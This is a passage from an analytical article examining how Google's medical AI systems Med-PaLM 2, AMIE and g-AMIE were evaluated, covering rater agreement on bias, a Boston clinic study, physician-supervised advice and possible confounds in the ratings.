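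Anyone with the full set of individual ratings could answer most of the open questions about agreement. They could count the wins, ties and losses for each specialist, calculate κ for each group and visit, and list the plans that all three specialists judged worse than the PCP's. Other physicians could then check whether those plans contain the same kinds of mistakes.

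## Do health equity experts, patients and physicians find the same faults?

All the agreement scores so far come from physicians. A panel of physicians could agree perfectly and still miss a fault that a patient or health equity expert would notice. Google tested this for one kind of fault, bias against groups of patients, by showing Med-PaLM 2's answers to three groups of raters.

The earlier rating form had a single question about bias, and physicians saw no sign of bias in 97.1% of their ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers. Singhal and colleagues had already said in the first Med-PaLM article that their approach was limited for assessing fairness. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) developed a form that lists six kinds of bias in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*. An answer can be inaccurate for some groups, leave out their experiences, or use stereotypes. It can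 also ignore causes outside a person's control, accept a prejudiced assumption in the question, or lead to some people getting less information or care.

### Three groups of raters and three tasks

Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 US consumers took part. The physicians came from the same pool as the Med-PaLM 2 raters. The equity experts worked in fields such as epidemiology, social work and public health, and five also had medical training. A survey company recruited the consumers to match the age and ethnic mix of the US population.

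In the first task, a rater reads one answer and decides whether it contains no bias, minor bias or significant bias. In the second, the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the more biased one, or declares a tie. In the third, the rater reads the answers to two questions that differ in one detail, such as the patient's race or location, and first decides whether the ideal answers should differ. A fever in a region with malaria, for example, calls for different tests than a fever in Norway. The rater then describes how the actual answers differ and decides whether together they show bias. Consumers did only the first task.

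Pfohl and colleagues assembled seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers.

| Type of question | Number rated | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Openly provocative | 182 | Detecting breast cancer in gay men |
| Well-meant, about US health disparities | 300 | Lung cancer screening without insurance |
| Written by people to target faults in earlier answers | 150 | A breathless Black patient whose oxygen monitor shows 98% |
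| Written by Med-PaLM 2 to target the same faults | 661 | Why minorities have worse skin cancer outcomes |
| Tropical diseases | 106 | Swollen legs in someone who sleeps without a mosquito net |
| Paired questions written by people | 123 pairs | Breast cancer risk for a White woman and a Black man |
| Paired questions written by Med-PaLM 2 | 200 pairs | Chances of a heart transplant for two different patients |

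The test of agreement on single answers used a mixed set of 240 questions, which combined the 140 consumer questions from the Med-PaLM studies with 100 of the provocative ones. Three physicians and three equity experts rated each answer. Each consumer rated three answers chosen at random, and each answer received about three consumer ratings.

### Physicians reported the least bias

On the mixed set, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings, equity experts in 22.0% and consumers in 42.9%. The relative differences were larger when each group's majority vote decided whether an answer was biased. By that measure, physicians found four biased answers out of 238, equity experts 19 and consumers 50.

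The gap between the two expert groups disappeared on the seven provocative sets, where physicians reported bias in 14.1% of ratings and equity experts in 12.6%. Oddly, the equity experts found less bias there than in the mixed set, which consists mostly of ordinary questions. Individual raters' habits may explain this, because one physician and one equity expert each supplied roughly a third of their group's ratings, and on most of the provocative sets only one rater from each group judged each answer.

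The groups also differed when they judged which of the two models gave the less biased answer to ordinary consumer questions. Physicians called a tie in 96% of pairs and equity experts in about 79%. When the equity experts saw a difference, they usually found Med-PaLM 2 less biased than Med-PaLM (19.3% of all pairs, compared with 2.0% the other way). Both groups judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased even more often when the other answer came from a physician, so the model's lead over physicians on bias doesn't depend on physicians being the judges.

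### Agreement within each group

Pfohl and colleagues published both Randolph's κ and Krippendorff's α, which corrects for how often raters use each category. The table shows both, along with the Randolph's κ that raters would get if their ratings were independent and they reported bias at the same rate.

| Task and group | Ratings reporting bias | Randolph's κ | κ expected from independent raters | Krippendorff's α |
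|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, physicians | 7.8% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Single answers, equity experts | 22.0% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Single answers, consumers | 42.9% | 0.52 (probably 0.04) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Paired questions, physicians | 12.7% | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.11 |
| Paired questions, equity experts | 18.3% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Pairs of answers, physicians | – | 0.66 | – | 0.01 |
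| Pairs of answers, equity experts | – | 0.60 | – | 0.25 |

The consumers' κ of 0.52 is almost certainly a mistake. Consumers reported bias in 43% of ratings, and their α was 0.02, so raw agreement must be about 52% and Randolph's κ about 0.04. The published κ seems to be the raw agreement. The researchers conclude that the consumers' κ values were comparable to the equity experts', but by the corrected figure, consumers agreed with one another far less than the experts did.

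Physicians agreed with each other most on single answers when agreement was measured by κ, but the equity experts were slightly ahead when it was measured by α, and by that measure no group agreed much on which answers were biased. At least one physician reported bias in about 50 answers, but a second physician also reported it in at most nine of them.

Physicians agreed even less on the paired questions. The published figures imply that exactly one physician reported bias in 37 of the 102 pairs used for this analysis, two did in one pair, and all three did in none. That is less overlap than chance would produce, which could happen if one strict physician made most of the reports. Pfohl and colleagues released the ratings, so other researchers can examine these cases, but they can't do the same for most of the AMIE scenarios.

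Singhal and colleagues suggested in their preprint that raters are more consistent when they see two answers together. The equity experts' α was indeed higher for pairs of answers than for single ones, but the physicians' α dropped almost to zero for pairs.

### The groups had different complaints

Two groups can report bias equally often and still object to different things. Raters who reported bias also ticked the kinds they saw, and how often they ticked each kind can be estimated from κ and α together. The same calculation reproduces the published rates for bias overall, provided the consumers' κ values are treated as raw agreement.

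| Kind of bias | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | 0.4% | 9% | 10% |
| Leaves out some groups' experiences | 2% | 11% | 11% |
| Stereotypes | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Ignores causes outside a person's control | 2% | 8% | 17% |
| Accepts a prejudiced assumption | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Could lead to less information or care | 1% | 5% | 9% |

In relative terms, physicians and health equity experts differ most on accuracy, where physicians might be expected to notice the most. Physicians called an answer inaccurate for some group in only three of 717 ratings. They may have judged answers for a typical patient, and equity experts for everyone who might read them. For example, an answer on joint pain that says young people are not at risk is a reasonable summary of osteoarthritis but wrong about juvenile arthritis.

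Consumers most often objected that an answer ignored causes outside a person's control. Someone who has gone without a check-up because the nearest clinic is two hours away may notice when an answer blames the patient for a late diagnosis.

### Why raters disagree more about bias than about medicine

The κ reported for Med-PaLM 2 implied a Fleiss' κ of at least 0.35 for agreement with scientific consensus, if the researchers counted two categories. The comparable figure for physicians rating bias is 0.09. On the paired questions, which come from a single study, physicians' α was 0.28 on whether the ideal answers should differ, which is largely a clinical question, but −0.11 on whether the actual answers showed bias. The equity experts showed the opposite pattern, with an α of −0.07 on the first question and 0.11 on the second, though that difference could be due to chance.

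Rarity can't be the main reason for the low agreement, because consumers reported bias in nearly half of their ratings and agreed least of all. It may still contribute among physicians, who reported bias in only 56 of 717 ratings. When reports are that rare, a few coincidences can change α a good deal.

Vague definitions probably matter more. An answer about incontinence that covers only women who have given birth may strike one rater as biased and another as merely incomplete. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have reported bias when an answer was poor but not biased. The wording of the form also had a large effect. At least one of three physicians reported bias in 121 or more of the answers in the mixed set with an early version of the form, and in about 50 with the final version.

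Among consumers, ratings also varied with the rater's background. Those aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings and those aged 65 or over in 22%, even though answers were assigned to raters at random. Black participants reported bias more often than White participants (59% and 37%), and the difference remained significant after adjustment for age and gender. Men and women hardly differed. By a rough calculation, age group accounts for about 13% of the variation in whether consumers reported bias, while the answer being rated accounts for only about 2%.

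These figures don't show who was right. Younger people may recognize bias that older people overlook, or they may use the word more freely. Each consumer rated only three answers, while the typical physician rated hundreds of items, so consumers had little chance to develop a consistent standard.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Pfohl and colleagues mostly treat disagreement as information. They write that low agreement "does not necessarily indicate poor rating quality", because the task is complex and the raters' experiences differ. They suggest that physicians may look for biological explanations, equity experts for social ones, and consumers for what matches their own lives. They recommend statistical methods that model disagreement instead of averaging it. But they also propose screening raters more carefully, helping them reach consensus and giving them fewer ratings at a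 time, which makes sense only if some of the disagreement is noise.

The best evidence that a single dissenting rater can be right comes from nine questions that physicians had written for an earlier study to test for racial misconceptions. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false claim about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, and only one rater in each group reported it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended adjusting kidney function estimates for race, although newer calculators leave race out. A majority vote in either group would have passed all of these answers. Nine questions are too few to estimate how often raters miss such errors.

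Med-PaLM 2's rates of bias are now of historical interest, but researchers still alter questions and compare the results. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) applies counterfactual reasoning to bias in language models, and *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) examines how non-medical changes to a case affect decisions by people and models. According to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), most evaluations still don't analyse whether a model's weaker performance on some conditions could worsen health inequities.

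### Six lay raters for Med-PaLM 2

The Med-PaLM 2 study also used lay raters, but only to judge how helpful and relevant the answers were. Singhal and colleagues recruited six people in India, aged 18 to 44 and without a medical background, and had three of them rate each answer to the 140 consumer questions. Limiting their task this way is sensible, because a layperson can tell whether an answer addressed her question but usually not whether a recommended dose is safe.

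The lay raters found Med-PaLM 2's answers significantly more helpful and relevant than Med-PaLM's. Physicians who rated answers to the same questions one at a time found no significant differences between the two models. The newer model may have improved mainly in ways that matter to lay readers, or the physicians' criteria may have left too little room to show improvement. The article's main text doesn't report how lay raters scored Med-PaLM 2 against physicians, so the lay ratings don't support the claim that the model did better than physicians. The agreement analysis covered only physicians, and six lay raters from one country can't represent everyone who looks up symptoms online.

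### Patient actors were not lay raters

In the first AMIE study, Tu and colleagues had 20 patient actors, ten in Canada and ten in India, rate the consultations they had just taken part in. The actors rated AMIE significantly higher than the primary care physicians on 25 of 26 axes. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied only when someone had pointed out a mistake, so Tu and colleagues could compare it in only 46 of the 159 scenarios.

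The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners with experience of OSCEs, although Tu and colleagues call their view that of the "lay participant". They knew what a well-structured consultation looks like and what examiners reward. Both the actors and the specialists favoured AMIE, but because the two groups had similar training, their agreement adds less than agreement between physicians and real patients would.

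The actors could judge whether the doctor listened and explained things clearly, but they were also playing a part. They weren't frightened by the chest pain they described, and they wouldn't have to pay for the tests or remember to take the tablets. A later study collected ratings from real patients, which are therefore a separate kind of evidence. Each actor's consultation was rated only by that actor, so we can't tell whether another actor would have felt the same.

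Tests with medically trained actors are also unlikely to show how a system treats people who struggle to describe their symptoms. In separate simulations, where a language model played the patient, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their study could reveal little about fairness and bias, and leave a full evaluation to later work.

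## Do the ratings hold in a real clinic and when a physician must sign off?

In the earlier simulations, actors played the patients and the physicians could only type. Two later studies came closer to ordinary practice. In a Boston clinic, AMIE talked with real patients before their appointments, and its lead over the primary care physicians disappeared. In a simulation where a physician had to approve all medical advice, AMIE stayed ahead of the clinicians it was compared with, but the supervising physicians and the independent raters often disagreed about what needed changing.

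### One hundred patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice in Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The patients had booked urgent appointments for a single complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that they didn't need emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Of 114 patients who started, 100 completed a conversation with AMIE, and 98 of those 100 went to their appointment.

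Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE asked about symptoms and medical history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched the whole conversation through a shared screen, could stop it if it became unsafe, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to whoever was seeing the patient. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but only for the researchers.

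The study calls all the treating clinicians PCPs, but 62 patients were booked with fully trained physicians, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners.

The supervising physicians didn't have to stop any of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of stops could still be almost 4%. They did step in with comments, and the preprint describes three, including one correcting AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The journal version counts one hallucination and five clinical clarifications, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*.

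### Similar plans overall, but PCPs' were more practical and cost-effective

Eight internists rated the differential diagnoses and management plans without being told which were AMIE's. Three of them rated each case, and the researchers used the median rating. The preprint lists the eight by their initials, which all match co-authors' initials. Some had also supervised conversations, but none rated a case they had supervised.

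The raters first scored each list and plan separately on five axes.

| Axis | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of differential diagnosis | No significant difference | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of plan | No significant difference | 0.1 |
| Safety of plan | No significant difference | 1.0 |
| Practicality of plan | PCPs better | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of plan | PCPs better | 0.004 |

The researchers corrected for testing five axes, which normally means multiplying each p-value by five. If the published values include this correction, the uncorrected p-value for appropriateness was about 0.02. The study may have been too small to confirm a real difference.

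The raters also compared the two side by side.

| Median verdict (98 cases) | PCP much better | PCP slightly better | Equal | AMIE slightly better | AMIE much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 9 | 9 | 67 | 11 | 2 |
| Management plan | 5 | 21 | 47 | 20 | 5 |

PCPs' plans won 26 cases and AMIE's won 25. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 15-point lead for the PCPs to a 13-point lead for AMIE, so "similar" doesn't mean the study showed them to be equal.

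The main text gives no agreement score for these ratings, and the medians show little about agreement. A median of "equal" could mean that all three raters saw no difference, or that one preferred the PCP's plan, one preferred AMIE's and one called a tie. If each rater had picked one of those three verdicts at random, the median would favour the PCP in 7 out of 27 cases, favour AMIE in another 7 and be a tie in 13. For 98 cases, that is about 25, 25 and 47, almost exactly the published result for management plans. The raters were probably not choosing at random, since they found clear differences in practicality and cost. But the medians could be the same whether the raters agreed about every plan or about none.

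### Could the raters tell which plan was AMIE's?

AMIE usually listed more diagnoses than the PCPs, so the researchers cut the longer list in each case to the length of the shorter one. They also used a Gemini model to rewrite all the management plans in a single format. Both steps removed clues that, in earlier studies, could have shown raters which answers came from AMIE.

Despite the blinding, the raters could often identify the source. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, which Brodeur and colleagues present as a sign that the blinding worked. But random guesses in 84% of cases would have been right in only 42% of all cases. When the raters did guess, they were right about 70% of the time.

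Shortening the lists may also have lowered AMIE's ratings. The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's full list in 56% of cases, among the first three in 75% and among the first seven in 90%. If a PCP's notes named only two conditions, raters saw only AMIE's first two, even if its third was correct.

### What the PCPs knew that AMIE didn't

The PCPs could examine the patient, read the medical record and hear how the patient spoke. They also had AMIE's transcript, with its list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians returned a survey for 60 of the 98 appointments, and in 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to look at AMIE's material. In 25 of the other 44, they thought it had changed, or might have changed, what they did. The comparison was therefore between AMIE alone and clinicians who often had AMIE's help.

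This could explain much of the difference in cost. Without an examination or a record, AMIE had more conditions to rule out, which adds to the cost of testing. A PCP who can see that a patient's eardrum is inflamed needs fewer tests than a system that has been told only that the ear hurts. But AMIE may also tend to recommend too much care. In the 2024 heart disease study, where AMIE and the cardiologists worked from the same test results, most of AMIE's errors involved unnecessary care.

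The PCPs also had an advantage on practicality, because the form asked whether a plan could be carried out "given the context of our health system". They worked in that system and knew, for instance, how quickly a patient could get a scan. Most of the raters worked there too.

In the simulated studies, by contrast, the unfamiliar text chat put the PCPs at a disadvantage. Removing that disadvantage would shrink AMIE's lead even if AMIE performed just as well. Routine complaints may shrink it further, since two competent plans for a sore throat will probably be similar. The clinic study used a newer version of AMIE, based on Gemini 2.5, which should have helped it. The study changed all of these at once, so it can't show how much each mattered.

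The study also can't show whether AMIE's lead in communication holds in a clinic, because nobody rated the PCPs' conversations. The raters gave AMIE's conversations very high scores, including the top score for eliciting the main complaint in 97 of 98 cases.

### How the researchers decided on the final diagnosis

In a scripted scenario, the correct diagnosis is known in advance. For the real patients, three internists read the medical records eight weeks after the appointment and chose the most reasonable diagnosis, without seeing AMIE's output. A laboratory test, scan or other investigation had confirmed the diagnosis in 46 cases, while the other 52 relied on a clinician's judgement. For example, if a PCP decided that a cough was viral and the patient never came back, a viral infection would usually remain the final diagnosis.

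This could favour the PCPs, because their own conclusions helped to set the standard for judging their differential diagnoses. But it could also favour AMIE, because the PCPs may have taken some of those conclusions from AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, as we would expect if they had, but the difference was not significant, and those cases may have been easier.

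### Patients gave lower ratings than physicians

Most patients rated AMIE's conversation favourably on nearly every axis, especially for being polite, listening and putting them at ease. On the four axes that patients and physicians assessed in the same way, including empathy, patients consistently gave lower scores than physicians did. The patients' scores also tended to be lower than those given by patient actors in earlier studies.

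The largest gap was in trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE was honest and trustworthy or that it would keep their information confidential. Actors have little reason to worry about confidentiality, because the medical history they type in isn't theirs. Most patients still said they would be happy to use AMIE again, and their general attitude towards AI improved after the conversation.

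These ratings may be too generous. The patients had volunteered, received $25 to $50, and knew that a physician was watching. They also filled in the survey after that physician had talked to them and corrected any mistakes.

Clinicians who had read AMIE's material found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 cases. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that in one case a clinician judged it somewhat harmful, fearing that the mention of lymphoma had made the patient anxious. A physician rating a differential diagnosis on paper might give credit for including lymphoma without considering how a patient would feel on reading it.

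### A restricted AMIE that leaves advice to a physician

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of AMIE called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which takes the patient's history but must not give individual medical advice. A second component checks each reply for advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A supervising physician edits these and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

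The study used 60 scripted scenarios with patient actors to compare g-AMIE with 20 PCPs who had only a few years of experience, and with a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Both groups followed the same rules as g-AMIE and wrote the same kinds of notes and messages. Another 20 PCPs with more experience acted as supervisors, without knowing who had taken each history. Then 19 independent PCPs rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the supervisors' decisions.

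| Measure | Judged by | g-AMIE | PCPs | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | Independent rater | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Asked about warning signs listed for the scenario | Independent raters | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | Supervisors | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Experience of supervising fair or better | Supervisors | 80% | 65% | 75% |
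| Good overall quality after supervision | Independent raters | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | Automatic grader | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Share of recommended next steps included | Automatic grader | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |

The patient actors also preferred g-AMIE. Its lead was large for diagnosis but only about five percentage points for the next steps. Its plans left out most of the steps recommended in the scenarios. The automatic grader ran on the same base model as g-AMIE, so the grader's scores are not fully independent evidence.

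The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the PCPs on most measures, which suggests that the task put PCPs at a disadvantage. PCPs normally give advice as they talk. One told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he would order a blood test to adjust her medication, before a supervisor had approved it. None of the clinicians had been specifically trained to work this way, and Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

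### Agreement on what counts as medical advice

Only one rater judged whether each conversation contained advice, and the boundary is unclear. For example, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure, which could count as advice or as part of taking the history.

The researchers had seen this problem while building the system. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, with 80% agreement. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many turns contained advice. To create the reference labels, the researchers averaged the ratings of the two students who agreed most (over 90%) and left out the third. The model that checks for advice matched these labels 96% of the time. Leaving out the third student made the labels more consistent, but that student may have been right about some of the difficult cases.

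Most of the published percentages for the study's other axes correspond to whole numbers out of 60. This is consistent with one verdict per scenario, but either one rater or several could have produced each verdict.

### Supervisors and independent raters often disagreed

Supervisors accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits. Independent raters thought the supervisor's decision was appropriate in only 50.0% of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43.3%, they thought the message hadn't been edited appropriately. In the two comparison groups, they judged only 40.0% and 28.3% of the decisions appropriate.

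The supervisors and the independent raters also disagreed about the value of the edits. Supervisors thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed changes that mattered clinically, but the raters saw no significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans after editing. For g-AMIE, the raters judged that the edits improved the differential diagnosis in four scenarios and worsened it in 13. A sign test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.05, so this is only weak evidence that the supervisors did harm. Edits to the other two groups' diagnoses helped more often, perhaps because those diagnoses had more room for improvement.

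The independent raters weren't necessarily right when they disagreed with the supervisors. The raters had been given the correct diagnosis and the recommended plan, which the supervisors didn't have. The supervisors were also editing for readers, and often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for each diagnosis. A busy colleague may appreciate that, but a rater checking for completeness may not. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups pictured different clinical settings, since the scenarios didn't specify one. A supervisor who imagines a small rural practice might send a patient with chest pain to hospital, while a rater who imagines a clinic with its own heart monitor might find that excessive.

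A supervising physician's approval is meant to protect the patient. If experienced physicians disagree this often about whether a message is ready to send, one physician's approval is weaker protection than the 93.3% acceptance rate suggests. The study could have measured this directly by giving the same note to two supervisors.

Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text took in the first AMIE study. But the two times come from separate studies, and physicians would probably be faster if they could talk to the patient.

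### Patient outcomes and later studies

Neither study measured whether patients recovered sooner or suffered fewer complications. In the clinic study, the researchers used the eight weeks of records to establish the diagnosis, and no comparison group saw a PCP without AMIE. The g-AMIE study had no real patients. Neither study tested AMIE without a physician watching or approving its advice, and the clinic study included nobody who needed emergency care.

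*The Lancet* published the clinic study in October 2026. Schaekermann (2026) announced it for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The title's claim is based on interviews and surveys in which patients and clinicians described better-prepared appointments. Testing the claim would require randomly assigning some patients to see their clinician without AMIE.

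Google DeepMind is also developing AI co-clinician, a system that can talk with patients by live audio and video. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a randomized simulation with 20 scenarios, 120 consultations and ten physicians playing the patients. Experienced physicians did better than the system, particularly at spotting critical warning signs and guiding physical examinations. In the earlier text-only study, g-AMIE asked about more warning signs than either comparison group, but the PCPs in that study were early in their careers and working under unfamiliar rules.

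## Could something other than medical quality explain the higher ratings?

Physicians usually preferred the model's work in the pairwise ranking and the simulated consultations. This may be partly because of its length or style, or because the physicians it was compared with did weak work. Google's researchers acknowledge several of these possibilities, and the referees for the 2026 disease management study raised others.

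### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues report that on the 140 consumer questions, Med-PaLM 2's answers had a median length of 794 characters (roughly 130 words), compared with 337.5 characters (roughly 55 words) for the physicians' answers. A longer answer has more room for relevant facts and also for mistakes. The pairwise results fit this pattern, since raters preferred the model's answers most often for recall of knowledge and preferred the physicians' answers only for having less inaccurate or irrelevant content.

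Singhal and colleagues concede that length may have improved the model's ratings, both in single-answer ratings and in pairwise comparisons. They also point out that a long answer isn't always the right one. If someone asks whether their symptoms are worrying, it may be better to ask about their medical history than to list every possible cause. The study tested only single replies, so it couldn't show the value of asking first.

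Length can't be the whole explanation, though. The first Med-PaLM's answers (median 565.5 characters) were also longer than the physicians', but clinicians rated them no higher on consensus and found inappropriate content in them far more often. Longer answers also don't always contain more irrelevant material. Med-PaLM 2 wrote longer answers than Med-PaLM, but when physicians compared the two, they found more inaccurate or irrelevant content in Med-PaLM 2's answer in 18.4% of pairs and in Med-PaLM's in 21.5%, a difference that wasn't significant.

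The extra text in a longer answer may also be medically useful, and length biases the ratings only when physicians reward text that adds nothing. Suppose two answers about headaches both recommend rest and fluids, but only one adds that a sudden, severe headache needs urgent care. A physician has good reason to prefer the longer answer.

Length probably contributed to Med-PaLM 2's lead in the pairwise ranking, but the published results don't show how much. The researchers could learn more from their existing ratings by looking only at pairs in which the physician's answer was at least as long as the model's. For a stricter test, they could add harmless but uninformative sentences to half of the answers and check whether the ratings rose.

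### What the physicians were asked to write

The physicians who answered the consumer questions knew they were writing for a layperson, but Singhal and colleagues gave them no clinical scenario and told them little about what the reader needed. A physician asked how serious atrial fibrillation is might write three sentences and assume the patient can ask a follow-up question. The researchers had trained Med-PaLM 2 on examples from the same question collections, so it had more guidance than the physicians on what a full answer looked like.

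Each physician also wrote only one answer per question, so the study did not compare the model with the range of answers that physicians might give. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future studies collect several answers to each question.

Three of the 15 raters had written some of the physicians' answers for the earlier Med-PaLM study. None of them rated their own answers, and eight to ten weeks passed between writing and rating. Any remaining preference for the physicians' style would have favored the physicians over the model.

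The sparse instructions probably led the physicians to write shorter answers than they could have, which would have helped the model most in the ratings for omissions. The instructions are a less convincing explanation for the model's lead on reasoning or harm.

### Could the raters recognize AMIE?

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's style was notably different from the PCPs', which limited how well blinding could work. A specialist who has read ten pairs of consultations may realize that the longer, tidier one always comes from the same source. Her opinion of AI could then raise or lower her scores.

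Recognizing AMIE doesn't necessarily lead raters to favour it. In the Boston clinic study, raters who guessed which plan was AMIE's were correct about 70% of the time, but they didn't prefer its plans overall.

Raters may like AMIE's style, whether or not they recognize it. One referee for the disease management study tried the system and found that it asked a lot of questions, like a medical student who couldn't yet diagnose. Palepu and colleagues, who ran the study, replied that AMIE may sometimes resemble a thorough trainee, but that blinded actors and clinicians preferred its conversations.

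Medical schools use objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs) to check that students ask the standard questions, so a system that asks all of them should score well. An experienced doctor might skip half of them once the patient's first two replies make the diagnosis clear. The marking scheme is therefore a more plausible source of bias than the imperfect blinding.

### Typing instead of talking

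Tu and colleagues also acknowledge that text chat may have constrained the PCPs in unfamiliar ways. The actors may have described their symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than many patients would. Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford who has received consultancy fees from Google DeepMind, similarly notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models* that real patients may not recognize which symptoms are important. PCPs who are good at drawing out confused patients had little chance to show that skill.

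A referee thought one disease management scenario was contrived. It concerned phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, and the symptoms pointed to the diagnosis more clearly than they usually do. Palepu and colleagues replied that they had included ample clues to test whether the doctor would recognize a rare disease that mustn't be missed, and that other scenarios were less clear-cut.

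Text chat explains AMIE's lead in communication better than its lead in planning, because the primary care physicians in the disease management study could take notes, reread the transcripts of earlier visits, and consult the guidelines for as long as they liked after each conversation.

The PCPs then had to fill in a long form that asked about other acceptable plans, the costs and side effects of the chosen one, and the patient's prognosis with and without treatment. A PCP may know all this but write only a line or two, especially when tired after several patients with three visits each. Fatigue doesn't shorten AMIE's answers. Specialists judged management reasoning from these answers, so some of AMIE's lead there may reflect how much the PCPs were willing to type.

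The disease management study came out after the clinic study, but the team ran its simulation in November 2024, five months before the clinic study began. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield is therefore mistaken about the order when he objects that the team went back to simulation after the clinic study had found PCPs' plans more practical and cost-effective. His broader point still holds, because AMIE's strongest results come from the setting that suits it best.

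### Were the PCPs a fair comparison?

The referee who tried AMIE also read the PCPs' conversations in two sample scenarios. In one, about rheumatoid arthritis, the PCP jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The referee called the PCP's behaviour "highly questionable" and showed the conversation to other physicians, who agreed it was concerning. The referee thought the PCP in the other scenario behaved much more like a real doctor.

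Palepu and colleagues replied that they had chosen the two scenarios to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides. They argued that physicians also vary in real practice and that an OSCE probably exaggerates the variation. They considered the variation a sign that AI is more consistent rather than a flaw in the study. They also shared the specialists' ratings for the two scenarios, which were generally higher for the second PCP, as the referee would have expected.

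The specialists therefore seem to have noticed the same weakness as the referee. But the reply's two hand-picked examples don't show how common such consultations were. The PCPs had a median of nine years' experience after training, though even an experienced doctor may take less care with an actor than with a real patient.

A few weak PCPs could have had a large effect. The 21 PCPs shared 100 scenarios, or about five each. At the first visit, the specialists approved only AMIE's overall plan in 25 scenarios and only the PCP's in two. Five PCPs who did badly every time could account for all 25.

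The researchers' significance tests treat the scenarios as independent, which overstates the precision of the results if some PCPs were consistently worse than others. If results for the same PCP had a correlation of 0.3, the 100 scenarios would give about as much information as 47 independent ones. By a rough calculation, AMIE's lead would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.002. How to interpret that lead would depend on whether AMIE did better than most of the PCPs or only the weakest quarter, which could be checked with results for each PCP.

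After a further revision, the referee still wouldn't recommend using the system without more transparency. The team then agreed to release all 120 scenarios, which the referee called an excellent contribution. Outside physicians can use these and AMIE's output to check whether the scenarios are realistic and AMIE's plans are sound, but they would also need the PCPs' conversations and plans to judge the comparison between AMIE and the PCPs.

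In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre argues that AMIE can't be independently evaluated because it isn't openly available, and that this limits how far anyone can trust its reported performance. The referees had temporary access to the system, but one person trying a few cases can't replace another team repeating the study.

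### British guidelines for PCPs in India and Canada

The disease management study used guidelines from two British sources, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and BMJ Best Practice. A referee asked whether this was fair to PCPs working in India and Canada, who might have done better if judged by local guidelines. Palepu and colleagues replied that doctors in other countries also use or adapt the British guidelines, and that the PCPs could consult them throughout the study. They accepted that the PCPs may have been less familiar with these guidelines, added this limitation to the article, and encouraged future studies to use local ones.

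The mismatch may have lowered the PCPs' scores for following the guidelines in detail. But they chose applicable guidelines about as often as AMIE did, and their plans conflicted with the guidelines only slightly more often, a difference that wasn't significant. Specialists in India and North America also judged whether each plan was appropriate overall, and they approved AMIE's plans more often. These specialists should have recognized sound local practice if the PCPs had been following it.

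Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that the comparison is "somewhat asymmetric", because AMIE was designed to build its plans around guidelines and physicians don't have to follow them in the same way. The researchers also restricted the form of AMIE's output so that it would cite its sources. Its near-perfect scores for referring to guidelines therefore partly reflect this design. Valencia adds that close adherence to guidelines may not be an advantage in practice, where doctors often have to adapt to individual patients.

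### Forty-five tests on the same 100 scenarios

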